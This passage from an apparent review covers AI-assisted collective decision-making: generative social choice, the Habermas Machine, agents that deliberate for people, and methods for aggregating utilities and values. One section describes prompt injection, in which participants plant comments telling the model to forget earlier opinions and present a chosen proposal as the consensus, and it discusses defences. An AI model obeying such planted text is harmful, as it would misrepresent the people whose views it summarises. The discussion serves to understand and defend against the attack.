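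Pournaras describes a test of a different kind of noise, the errors AI models make when predicting how non-voters would have voted. Across 363 scenarios, these errors changed the results of proportional methods less than they changed the results of the popularity rule. False accounts can still distort a budget, because each account gets a full share. Someone who added 25 accounts to a vote among 100 residents would control a fifth of the money. Aarau checked eligibility using an encoded form of voters' social security numbers.

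## Language models that write the options people choose among

A participatory budget can fund only projects that residents have proposed, and the other rules so far also start from a fixed list of options. A fixed list works badly when the decision is about a text, such as a policy or a summary of public opinion, because nobody can list every possible wording in advance. A language model can write new options and predict how each person would vote on them. This can produce compromises that no member of the group had thought of, but it also replaces some ballots with predictions, and even a very robust voting rule will count the wrong votes if those predictions are wrong.

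### Generative social choice

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) set out to summarise many people's written opinions in a short list of statements, called a slate, in which each statement represents an equal share of the people. Their system uses a language model to predict how any person would rate any statement, based on what that person has written, and to write new statements for groups of a given size.

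With n people and k statements, each statement should represent n/k people. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Write the statement that does best among the n/k people who like it most, judged by the lowest rating in that group.
2. Assign the statement to those people.
3. Remove them, and repeat with everyone else until there are k statements.

Suppose six people want three statements about cars in their town centre, so each statement represents two people. Four want to ban cars and two want to keep them. The table shows how they would rate four possible statements from 0 to 6, though a real model could write many others.

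| Statement | Persons 1 and 2 | Persons 3 and 4 | Persons 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Ban cars | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| B: Ban cars, except for disabled drivers | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C: Keep cars and add parking | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| D: Ban cars for a year, then vote again | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A wins the first round because two people give it a 6. After persons 1 and 2 are removed, B wins with two ratings of 5, and the last pair gets C. The four opponents of cars get two statements and the two supporters get one, in proportion to their numbers. Without the removals, A would win every round. A system that looked for a single statement nobody disliked would choose D, which is nobody's favourite.

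#### The guarantee

If the model performs both tasks perfectly, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation, a variant of the condition used for committees and budgets. Each person is assigned one statement, with equal numbers of people assigned to each. Under this condition, for any rating θ, no group of n/k or more people would all rate some other statement at θ or higher while each rates their assigned statement below θ. This holds for every statement anyone could write, including those the model never produced.

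Suppose, for contradiction, that such a group existed, and consider the first round in which the algorithm removed one of its members. The whole group was still present at the start of that round, so the model could have written the statement that they would all rate at θ or higher. The statement it chose did at least as well, so everyone assigned to it rated it at θ or higher. That includes the removed member, which contradicts the assumption.

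The groups must be equal in size because ordinary justified representation would accept a slate with one statement for the four opponents of cars and two for the two supporters, as long as everyone approved of at least one statement. Extended justified representation rules this out by counting all the statements a person likes, but it can favour bland statements. Suppose two people each rate their own favourite statement 3 and the other's favourite 0, and both rate each of two compromises 2. The two compromises give each person a total of 4, while the two favourites give each a total of 3. Fish and colleagues prefer the favourites, because each person needs only one statement that expresses their view well.

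The writing step is difficult with large populations, because the model has to read the opinions of everyone who remains. If it can read only an eighth of the people at a time, the number of requests needed to guarantee a fair slate can grow exponentially with the population. The proof uses a hypothetical population in which almost every small group has a statement that only its members like. If opinions are more regular than that, a random sample is enough, and its size does not depend on the population's.

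#### The first pilots

In the 2023 pilot, 100 US residents wrote about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The system produced five statements expressing concerns about privacy, user control and truthfulness. Of another 100 residents, 75 said one of the statements captured their opinion perfectly, and 18 said one mostly did. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how well a simpler method would have done.

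A second pilot, on abortion in August 2024, included such a comparison. The researchers also asked the language model GPT-4o to write five statements directly from everyone's answers. They then assigned 100 new people to the statements in groups of 20 and asked them to rate how well their statement captured their view. On a scale from 0 to 6, the algorithm's slate averaged 5.31 and the direct slate 5.15. The algorithm's slate received one of the two highest ratings from 84 people, and the direct slate from 78, so much of the success came from the model rather than the algorithm.

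The difference in proportionality was larger. The researchers looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five people under the algorithm and nine under the direct method. Violating the guarantee would take a group of 20. The check covered only ten statements, so it cannot rule out a violation involving a statement that neither method wrote.

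### When the model's answers are wrong

In the abortion pilot, GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time. It was worse at finding groups of like-minded people, so the researchers found the groups with a separate clustering method and had the model write a statement for each.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, worked out how much such errors weaken the guarantee. They describe the errors with four numbers:

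- β is the most by which a predicted rating can be wrong.
- γ is the share of the possible supporters that a written statement is sure to win. A γ of 1 means that no other statement would have won more.
- δ is how much lower those supporters may rate it than the level the system asked for.
- μ is the share of the permitted length that the model effectively uses, since GPT-4o often wrote less than the limit allowed.

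The guarantee then covers only groups at least 1/(γμ) times as large as before, and only cases in which every member would gain more than 2β + δ rating points. The prediction error β counts twice because the system may overrate the statement it assigns and underrate the one it passes over. No algorithm can improve on 2β + δ, and the factor of 1/(γμ) is close to the best possible when the slate contains many statements.

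Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.8, δ is 0 and μ is 1. With 100 people and five equal statements, the guarantee protects groups of 25 instead of 20, and only if each member would gain more than two points. If predictions could be wrong by three points on the scale from 0 to 6, each member would have to gain more than six points, which is impossible, so the guarantee would protect nobody. The measured error of 0.93 is an average, so some predictions were worse, and β may well be too large for the guarantee to offer much protection. In simulations with random errors, however, the slates were much more proportional than the worst-case limits required.

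#### PROSE

The same three researchers built PROSE, the Proportional Slate Engine, which limits the total length of the slate instead of the number of statements. Each person has an equal share of the words, much as each voter has an equal share of the money in the Method of Equal Shares. If 80 people share 160 words, a 30-word statement needs 15 supporters. PROSE first looks for statements that enough people would give the highest rating, then gradually lowers the rating it requires.

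The researchers tested PROSE on three sets of 80 online drug reviews, two about birth control and one about an obesity drug. A fourth set came from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, who had discussed improvements to their city on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's comments. The table shows the average score, from 1 to 6, that people would supposedly give their assigned statement. The number in brackets is the share of 100 alternative statements that revealed a violation of proportionality.

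| Method | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| One statement for each cluster of similar people | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
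| One request to GPT-4o, with everyone's comments | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| One request to GPT-4o, with only the topic | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE had the highest average score in every column, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 comparisons. But GPT-4o produced both the statements and the scores, and none of the reviewers or residents rated anything. The researchers scored the statements with a different prompt from the one PROSE used. The two prompts gave only weakly related answers, which makes the test more independent but also means that at least one of them predicted people's views poorly. The results therefore show that the algorithm satisfies a simulated population better than simpler methods do, which is weaker evidence than the pilots with real raters provide.

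### The Habermas Machine

A slate can contain statements that contradict one another, but sometimes a group needs a single text. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind to write such a text. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

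Up to five people privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves. They write criticisms of the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

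The voting rule is independent of clones, so very similar drafts do not split the vote if each person ranks them next to each other. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that using rankings instead of ratings also limits the gain from exaggerating. They report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

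#### Experiments

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one of them, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant who had received some training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. People chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length (126 words against 105). The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine is better than an experienced mediator.

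When the machine revised its statements in response to criticism, participants preferred the revised version to the first about two-thirds of the time. To check that they were not simply rewarding their own effort, the researchers gave other groups some revisions from a version of the machine that had not seen those groups' criticisms. People preferred the revisions that took the criticisms into account.

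The process also changed people's minds. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general.

The researchers measured how much influence minorities had by placing each opinion and statement on a line from agreement to disagreement. Minorities made up 29% of the people on average and had 29% of the weight in the first statements, rising to 36% after the criticisms. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

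The researchers repeated the experiment with a representative sample of 200 British residents and found similar levels of endorsement and a similar rise in agreement. Independent confirmation would still be valuable because the same team ran both experiments.

#### Criticism

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the scholar Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas did not want discussion organised around reaching it. The machine's designers reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. The machine does little for these relationships, because participants never communicate with one another.

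The 2026 review by Tessler and colleagues warns that statements written to satisfy thousands of people could become short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether the system had invented some of the opinions. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two more stages. People could check the statements at every stage. But a minority of 10% would have only about one person at each table, so its views might disappear at the first stage unless the system deliberately carried them forward.

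### AI agents that deliberate for people

Even with an AI mediator, people must read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies limited human attention as the main obstacle to larger deliberations and proposes AI representatives to address it. Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested the idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (November 2026). An agent interviews a person about a topic, then speaks for that person in a discussion with other people's agents. After each round, a separate model revises the group's policy.

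The study had 746 participants from the United States, each of whom tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In the first, they discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, their own agent took their place. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and decided the budget alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average satisfaction was 7.6 with direct discussion, 6.9 with an agent and 6.1 with the single system.

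On a questionnaire that participants completed after each process, agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct discussion. They closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Agents closed less of the satisfaction gap on two other measures. By the reported effect sizes, they closed about 58% when participants compared the three processes at the end and 40% when participants gave ratings during the discussion.

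Participants in this study's direct discussions talked to machines, so the results do not show how agents compare with a meeting between people. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to imagine that comparison. A participant could also be satisfied with an agent that represented them poorly, though participants generally thought theirs had represented them well.

#### How instructions buy influence

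Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people and randomly varied the agents' instructions. They measured an agent's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one its simulated person wanted, from 0 (no overlap) to 100 (identical). Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state preferences as numbers. Speaking later in each round also increased their influence. Agents told to exaggerate their numbers had less influence than agents told to state them accurately.

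An agent's influence also depended on its underlying model, with agents running on Claude Opus 5 having the most and those on Mistral Large the least. If people bring their own agents, those with access to better models could therefore gain an advantage.

A second experiment measured the size of these effects in 6,000 discussions in which all the agents used Google's Gemini models. On average, the final budget scored 75.0 points for how well it matched a person's wishes if their agent took part and 68.8 if it did not, a difference of 6.2 points. Asking for 100 words per message instead of 5 raised this score by about 3.4 points, and asking for the least cooperative behaviour instead of the most raised it by about 3.1. Each of these instructions therefore had about half the effect of having an agent at all.

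People have a reason to ask for a stubborn and long-winded agent. Participants with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, relative to discussing the budget themselves, than other participants did. If everyone asked for one, the advantage would largely cancel out, but the discussion could become less useful. An organiser can give every agent the same number of words and rotate the speaking order. Equalising stubbornness is harder, since some people have good reasons not to compromise.

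Agents can also agree too easily. In 1,000 earlier discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, every one ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The simulated people rated their own group's policy 4.65 out of 5 for how well it represented them, but still rated other groups' policies 3.97. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed sum forces people to disagree.

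### Bias, prediction errors and planted instructions

A language model that writes the options for a vote can influence the decision even if the vote itself is fair. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studies a mathematical model in which an AI system rewrites the opinions people exchange, and shows how the system's bias can shift the opinion the group settles on. It also cites research in which language models gave left-leaning answers to opinion polls and poorly reflected the views of elderly people.

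The Habermas Machine's designers looked for this effect in their experiment with 200 residents. They checked whether groups moved towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way more than the group's own opinions did. They found no significant link, but the estimated effect was positive and the sample was too small to rule out a modest bias. The test measured only whether statements leaned towards agreement or disagreement, so it could not detect whether the model consistently left out an argument.

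Prediction errors do more harm when they fall mainly on one group. If a model predicts the majority's votes accurately and a minority's votes almost at random, the minority's predicted votes largely cancel each other out, even though the voting rule weights every vote equally. *The Empty Chair* (2025) cites studies in which models predicted minority views less accurately and tended to caricature them. More information about each person reduced the problem. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Every model represented people less well if they considered their own opinion a minority view.

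Simulated discussions can also misrepresent a whole population. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used survey records from a 2017 South Korean poll about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. It created 498 agents per language model from the participants' first answers. The agents reproduced neither the participants' starting opinions nor how those opinions changed after discussion. This is a reason not to replace people with simulations, though an agent that has just interviewed its user has better information.

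A participant can also write instructions to the model instead of an opinion. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tests comments that tell a model to forget all previous opinions and support a particular proposal as the consensus. The designers of both generative social choice systems list such attacks as an unsolved risk. Their systems have a partial defence because the model predicts each person's ratings separately, a separation that agents who talk to one another lack. An instruction may change the statements the model writes, but it is not part of the input for predicting other people's ratings unless the model copies it into a statement.

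Fish and colleagues propose a check that would guard against all three problems. Participants would vote on the model's statements and on statements by other participants. The organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed that the slate had failed a large enough group. The result would then be no worse than that of an ordinary process that chose among the participants' own statements, even if the model were completely corrupted. But the check requires people to read and rate many statements, and it cannot reveal a better option that no participant thought to write.

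## Combining value systems measured on different scales

Generative social choice predicts how each person would rate a statement from 0 to 6, and treats one person's 5 as equal to another's. That assumption is harder to defend when the inputs are the values behind people's choices, such as how much one person cares about freedom and another about safety. Adding such numbers requires a common unit, and multiplying them requires a common zero. Ranking policies separately for each person requires neither, but ignores who has more at stake. Some critics conclude that preferences are the wrong thing to combine, and would instead ask people which values are wiser.

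### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. He considered preferences between lotteries, such as a 30% chance of one outcome and a 70% chance of another. He assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and that the collective preferences have the same form. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two lotteries if everyone is, and prefers one if everyone does. Up to a constant, the group's utility for an outcome x must then be

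U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and the weights wᵢ are the same for every outcome.

If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, the group must be indifferent between them, so the group's utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. A coin toss between x and y gives each person the average of their utilities for x and y, and it must also give the group the average of its own utilities for them. The function from individual utilities to group utility therefore preserves averages, which means it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

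*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the theorem's conclusion holds approximately when the assumptions nearly hold. But the theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine how large the weights should be. A utility function describes a person's choices between lotteries equally well after we multiply it by ten, so a weight of 1 on one scale is a weight of 0.1 on another. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because someone with an equal chance of becoming each person would want the highest average utility. But equal weights have no definite meaning until we choose a unit of utility for each person. Scholars still dispute whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. According to *Measure of Morality* (2025), Amartya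 Sen and John Weymark argue that it does not, while John Broome and McCarthy argue that it does.

### Adding and multiplying utilities

Suppose 60 people value options A, B and C at 1, 0.7 and 0, and 40 people value them at 0, 0.6 and 1. With equal weights, B has the highest total at 66, followed by A at 60 and C at 40. A wins if the weight on each of the 40 people is less than 0.75 times the weight on each of the 60, and C wins if it is more than 2.625 times. Harsanyi's theorem allows all three results.

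An alternative to the sum is Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, named after the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Kaneko and Nakamura with defining it in 1979 as a measure of social welfare. The table gives its geometric mean, which ranks options the same way as the product but is easier to read. The last column shows maximin, which picks the option with the highest utility for the worst-off person. Each cell gives the winner, then the scores of A, B and C.

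| Reports | Sum | Nash welfare | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | B (60, 66, 40) | B (0, 0.66, 0) | B (0, 0.6, 0) |
| The sixty report 0.5 for B | A (60, 54, 40) | B (0, 0.54, 0) | B (0, 0.5, 0) |
| The forty multiply their numbers by 10 | C (60, 282, 400) | B (0, 1.65, 0) | B (0, 0.7, 0) |
| The forty add 1 to their numbers | B (100, 106, 80) | A (1, 0.97, 0) | A (1, 0.7, 0) |

When utilities are summed, the sixty can make A win by understating how much they like B, and the forty can make C win by using a larger scale, even if they have no more at stake than before. A change of scale does not affect which option wins under Nash welfare, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every option's product by ten. But adding 1 to all of the forty's utilities makes A the Nash welfare winner, even though it does not change which option has the highest sum.

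Nash welfare therefore needs an agreed zero point for each person. In a negotiation, this is what the person gets if the talks fail. A population choosing a chatbot's values has no obvious equivalent. The zero also lets each person veto an option. If one of the hundred reports 0 for B, B's product falls to 0 and B ties with A and C.

Peitler and Schlag also object that no collective preference obeying expected utility theory yields Nash's solution. In the example, A and C both have a Nash welfare of 0, but a coin toss between them gives everyone an expected utility of 0.5. The product therefore ranks the lottery above both of its prizes, which expected utility theory forbids. This may not be a fault. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that tossing a coin for something two people both need is fairer than giving it to one of them. A sum of utilities does not reflect that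 difference, because the coin toss does not change the total.

### Rescaling each person's utilities

A designer can instead put everyone on the same scale before adding. Range normalisation, the 0-to-1 rescaling in Peitler and Schlag's rules, would undo the effect of the forty multiplying by ten. It resembles the limit on utilities that bounded distortion. But it does not stop the sixty from understating B, because their best and worst options stay the same.

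Rescaling also lets people change the weights by adding options. Suppose the forty propose an option D, which they value at 0.5 and the sixty value at −3. The sixty's range grows from 1 to 4, so rescaling makes the differences between their other options a quarter as large. C then wins with 85 points to 79.5 for B, although D comes last.

Peitler and Schlag's version based on all conceivable options avoids this problem, but someone must decide which options are conceivable. Their version based on the available options can fail even in the example of the sick child. If the only choice is between giving four children a toy each and curing the fifth, every child's preference gets the same weight, so the method selects the toys.

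Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of spread that uses every option, not only the best and worst. In the original example it picks B, and after the forty add D it also switches to C. A further weakness is that its weights depend on how many versions of each option are on the list. Adding nine exact copies of A would lower the weight of each of the forty, relative to each of the sixty, from 1.02 to 0.91, but would not change anyone's range.

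The most fundamental objection to both methods is that they give someone who barely cares the same total weight as someone whose livelihood is at stake, as quadratic voting does when everyone gets equal credits.

### Between the sum and the worst-off person

Maximin protects people from the worst outcomes. The philosopher John Rawls defended a version of it using a thought experiment similar to Harsanyi's, as *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) explains, but reached a very different conclusion. Maximin does not need a common unit, but it must compare how well off different people are, which is why adding 1 to the forty's utilities changed its choice.

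Maximin's main problem is that it ignores everyone except the worst-off. Suppose one plan gives one person 0.31 and 99 people 0.32 each, while another gives the one person 0.30 and the 99 people 1 each. Maximin picks the first. The sum has the opposite problem, since even tiny benefits can outweigh any harm to one person if enough people receive them. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) studies whether a rule can avoid both "tyrannies". It proves that one natural pair of conditions, one aimed at each problem, is inconsistent. A different pair is consistent, but only if the rule's ranking may change when an exact copy of the whole population is added.

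Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, offer a family of rules that runs between these extremes. They define a value system as a set of values, a set of actions, a judgment of how far each action promotes or demotes each value, and an order of priority among the values. Their method looks for the consensus with the smallest overall distance from everyone's value systems. If person i gives item j the number Rᵢ[j] and has weight wᵢ, it finds the consensus numbers R[j] that minimise

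(Σ wᵢ |Rᵢ[j] − R[j]|ᵖ)^(1/p),

summed over all people and items. The designer sets p. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises the total distance, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it minimises the largest distance for any one person.

Suppose 60 people give affordable energy a priority of 0.2 and 40 people give it 0.8. The consensus is 0.2 when p is 1, 0.44 when p is 2, 0.47 when p is 3 and 0.5 when p is ∞. When p is 1, the consensus is the median, so the 40 would have no effect even if they cared far more than the 60. The "utilitarian" end of the family is therefore closer to majority rule than to Harsanyi's sum. When p is ∞, the size of a group has no effect. If 99 people chose 0.2 and one chose 1, the consensus would be 0.6, so one person could move it a long way by exaggerating.

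*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) first applied the method to survey data from the European Values Study. The later paper added data from a Dutch municipality, where residents divided 100 points among six energy policies. It also measured how much the majority gives up as p rises.

In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) think an intermediate p could balance majorities and minorities, but admit that the right p is hard to find. Without a principle for choosing p, whoever sets it can choose among a range of results. They also warn that people may mean different things by the same value. Some associate security with gun control and others with owning a gun, and an average of the two may describe nobody's view. They suggest treating these as separate values, such as public and personal security.

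A consensus on values can also lead to a decision that nobody would make based on their own values. Suppose one energy project scores 1 for affordability and 0 for reliability, a second scores the reverse, and a third scores 0.6 on both. Someone who gives affordability a priority of 0.2 and reliability 0.8 chooses the second project, and someone with the opposite priorities chooses the first. At the consensus of 0.44, the third project wins. This may be a good compromise, but Abia Alonso and colleagues argue that a designer who cares about decisions should measure the distance between the decisions that value systems lead to, instead of between the value systems.

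### Comparing a policy with all possible policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) combines people's values without using their scale. It considers an AI system that chooses an action in each state it enters, where people assign different rewards to those actions. A researcher can try to infer a person's rewards from their behaviour, but the best behaviour stays the same when all the rewards double, so the researcher cannot learn the scale needed to add different people's rewards together.

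Their solution is to score a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid shape with flat sides. A person's expected reward is a linear function of the coordinates, so a flat cut through the policy's point separates the policies they like less from the rest. The policy's score for that person is the volume on the less-liked side as a fraction of the whole.

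In the example with A, B and C, there is one state and three actions, so the policies are lotteries and the shape is a triangle. The sixty prefer B to 70% of the triangle, and the forty prefer it to 60%. These numbers do not change if the forty multiply their utilities by ten or add 1 to them.

#### Quantile fairness and vetoes

A policy is q-quantile fair if every person likes it at least as much as a share q of all policies. In the example, always choosing B achieves 60%. Choosing B 95% of the time and C 5% of the time achieves 64%, the highest level possible.

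Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves at least

((m − 1)/m)^(m − 1),

where m is the number of pairs of a state and an action. This is 44% for three pairs and never falls below 1/e, or about 37%. The proof uses the polytope's centre of gravity. By an old theorem in geometry, any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so everyone likes the central policy at least as much as that share. This policy ignores what people want, so an algorithm then searches for a fairer one.

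Quantile fairness gives each person the same protection, however many others agree with them. If 99 people had the preferences of the sixty and one person had those of the forty, the fairest lottery would be the same. The proportional veto core takes group size into account by letting any x% of people veto x% of the policies. A group can block a policy if its members all prefer a large enough set of other policies to it. For 40% of people, that set must make up more than 60% of the total volume. The forty can block A, and the sixty can block C. B is in the core, as are mixtures of B with up to 18% of A or up to 7% of C. To find a policy in the core, the algorithm lets each of n people in turn remove roughly 1/n of the original volume, starting with the policies they like least.

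#### What it costs to compute

Computing exact volumes is slow in high dimensions, but computers can approximate them efficiently, and both algorithms then run in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Voting rules are harder to adapt. Finding the policy that is the favourite of the most people is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient in all cases, and so is even getting close to the maximum. Alamdari and colleagues leave open how hard the Borda count is to compute.

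The researchers tested the rules on a simulated inspector who monitors five warehouses, with 243 states, six actions and up to ten people who care about different warehouses. The voting and fairness rules each took less than ten minutes per case, but sampling the 500,000 random policies used to estimate the shares took up to two hours. With five people who each cared about one warehouse, the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 for the sum of rewards, 0.29 for maximin and 0.02 for the fairest quantile. The comparison favours the new rules because the researchers gave people randomly different reward scales, then removed those scales before judging fairness. If the differences in scale had reflected real stakes, it would have been right to let them affect the sum.

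The method is still far from practical for language models. Alamdari and colleagues say it needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions. The method avoids the problem of scale, but its results depend on how the designer lists the actions, because adding a clone of an action can change them. If the example included an exact copy of A, the triangle would become a pyramid with more volume near A. The fairest lottery would then change from 95% B and 5% C to 78% B and 22% for A and its copy together.

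### The case against combining preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that better scaling would not solve the main problem, because preferences are a poor record of what people value. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reason. People construct preferences from values such as honesty or health, and may do so differently in another setting. Sometimes they have no preference. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a richer one without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not consider them equally good. No single utility function can represent this, so Harsanyi's first assumption can fail even for one person.

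Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the judgments AI developers collect often measure something other than welfare. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but that does not settle whether it should. If most annotators overlook a form of discrimination, pooling their judgments will train the system to overlook it too. The researchers suggest giving copyright holders a veto in the first case and giving more weight to the people most at risk in the second.

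They accept reward models for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can usually say how they trade quality against cost. For systems with a wider role, they propose standards that the affected people negotiate, such as norms for a good assistant. People who disagree about what is best overall may still agree on such norms. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, different groups can use different systems.

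Defenders of preferences can reply that we should count only the preferences people would have if they were informed and unbiased. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) answers that this reply relies on other values, because we cannot work out from preferences what counts as full information or as bias. The paper calls for models that record why people hold a value and how values support one another, but concedes that this approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

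Negotiation does not entirely avoid the measurement problem either. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also favours standards based on agreement, but defines mutual benefit by people's preferences or welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an agreement may be fair if everyone gains relative to a fair starting position. Someone must still choose that starting position, which is the same problem as choosing the zero point in Nash welfare.

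### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built one of the alternatives that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, and which the person considers part of living well. Their process has three steps:

1. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should respond to a difficult request, and turns each person's answers into a "values card". If someone gives a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asks what they have paid attention to in choices of their own.
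2. A language model writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation.
3. PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages, scores the values. It gives a value more credit if the values pointing to it also score highly. If people think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, then D benefits from both judgments.

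They tried the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. Participants saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. The same share felt well represented. The process also scored higher on questions about legitimacy than Collective Constitutional AI, in which people vote on one another's proposed principles for an AI system.

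Klingefjord and colleagues also looked for signs that the graph ranks the values of people with relevant expertise more highly. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario, and personal experience is only a rough measure of wisdom.

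The graph still aggregates judgments, though Klingefjord and colleagues present it as an alternative to aggregation. A majority decides each arrow, so a minority can lose every comparison, and the arrows can form a cycle, as majority preferences can. The researchers ignored the one cycle they found, but suggest voting or separate AI systems for cycles like it.

The language model also has a lot of influence, because it writes the cards and writes each story so that the change looks like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing some participants the same change in reverse would help test this.

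Interviews may also miss how people make decisions. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested whether an hour-long interview by a language model helped a model predict 46 people's decisions on questions involving values. The model given the interviews did no better than one given no information about the person, although the interviews did improve predictions of personality type. The moral graph uses a different interview and is meant to find values that people endorse, not to predict their choices. A more direct test of the graph would be to train a model on it and ask people to judge the model's answers, which Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet done.
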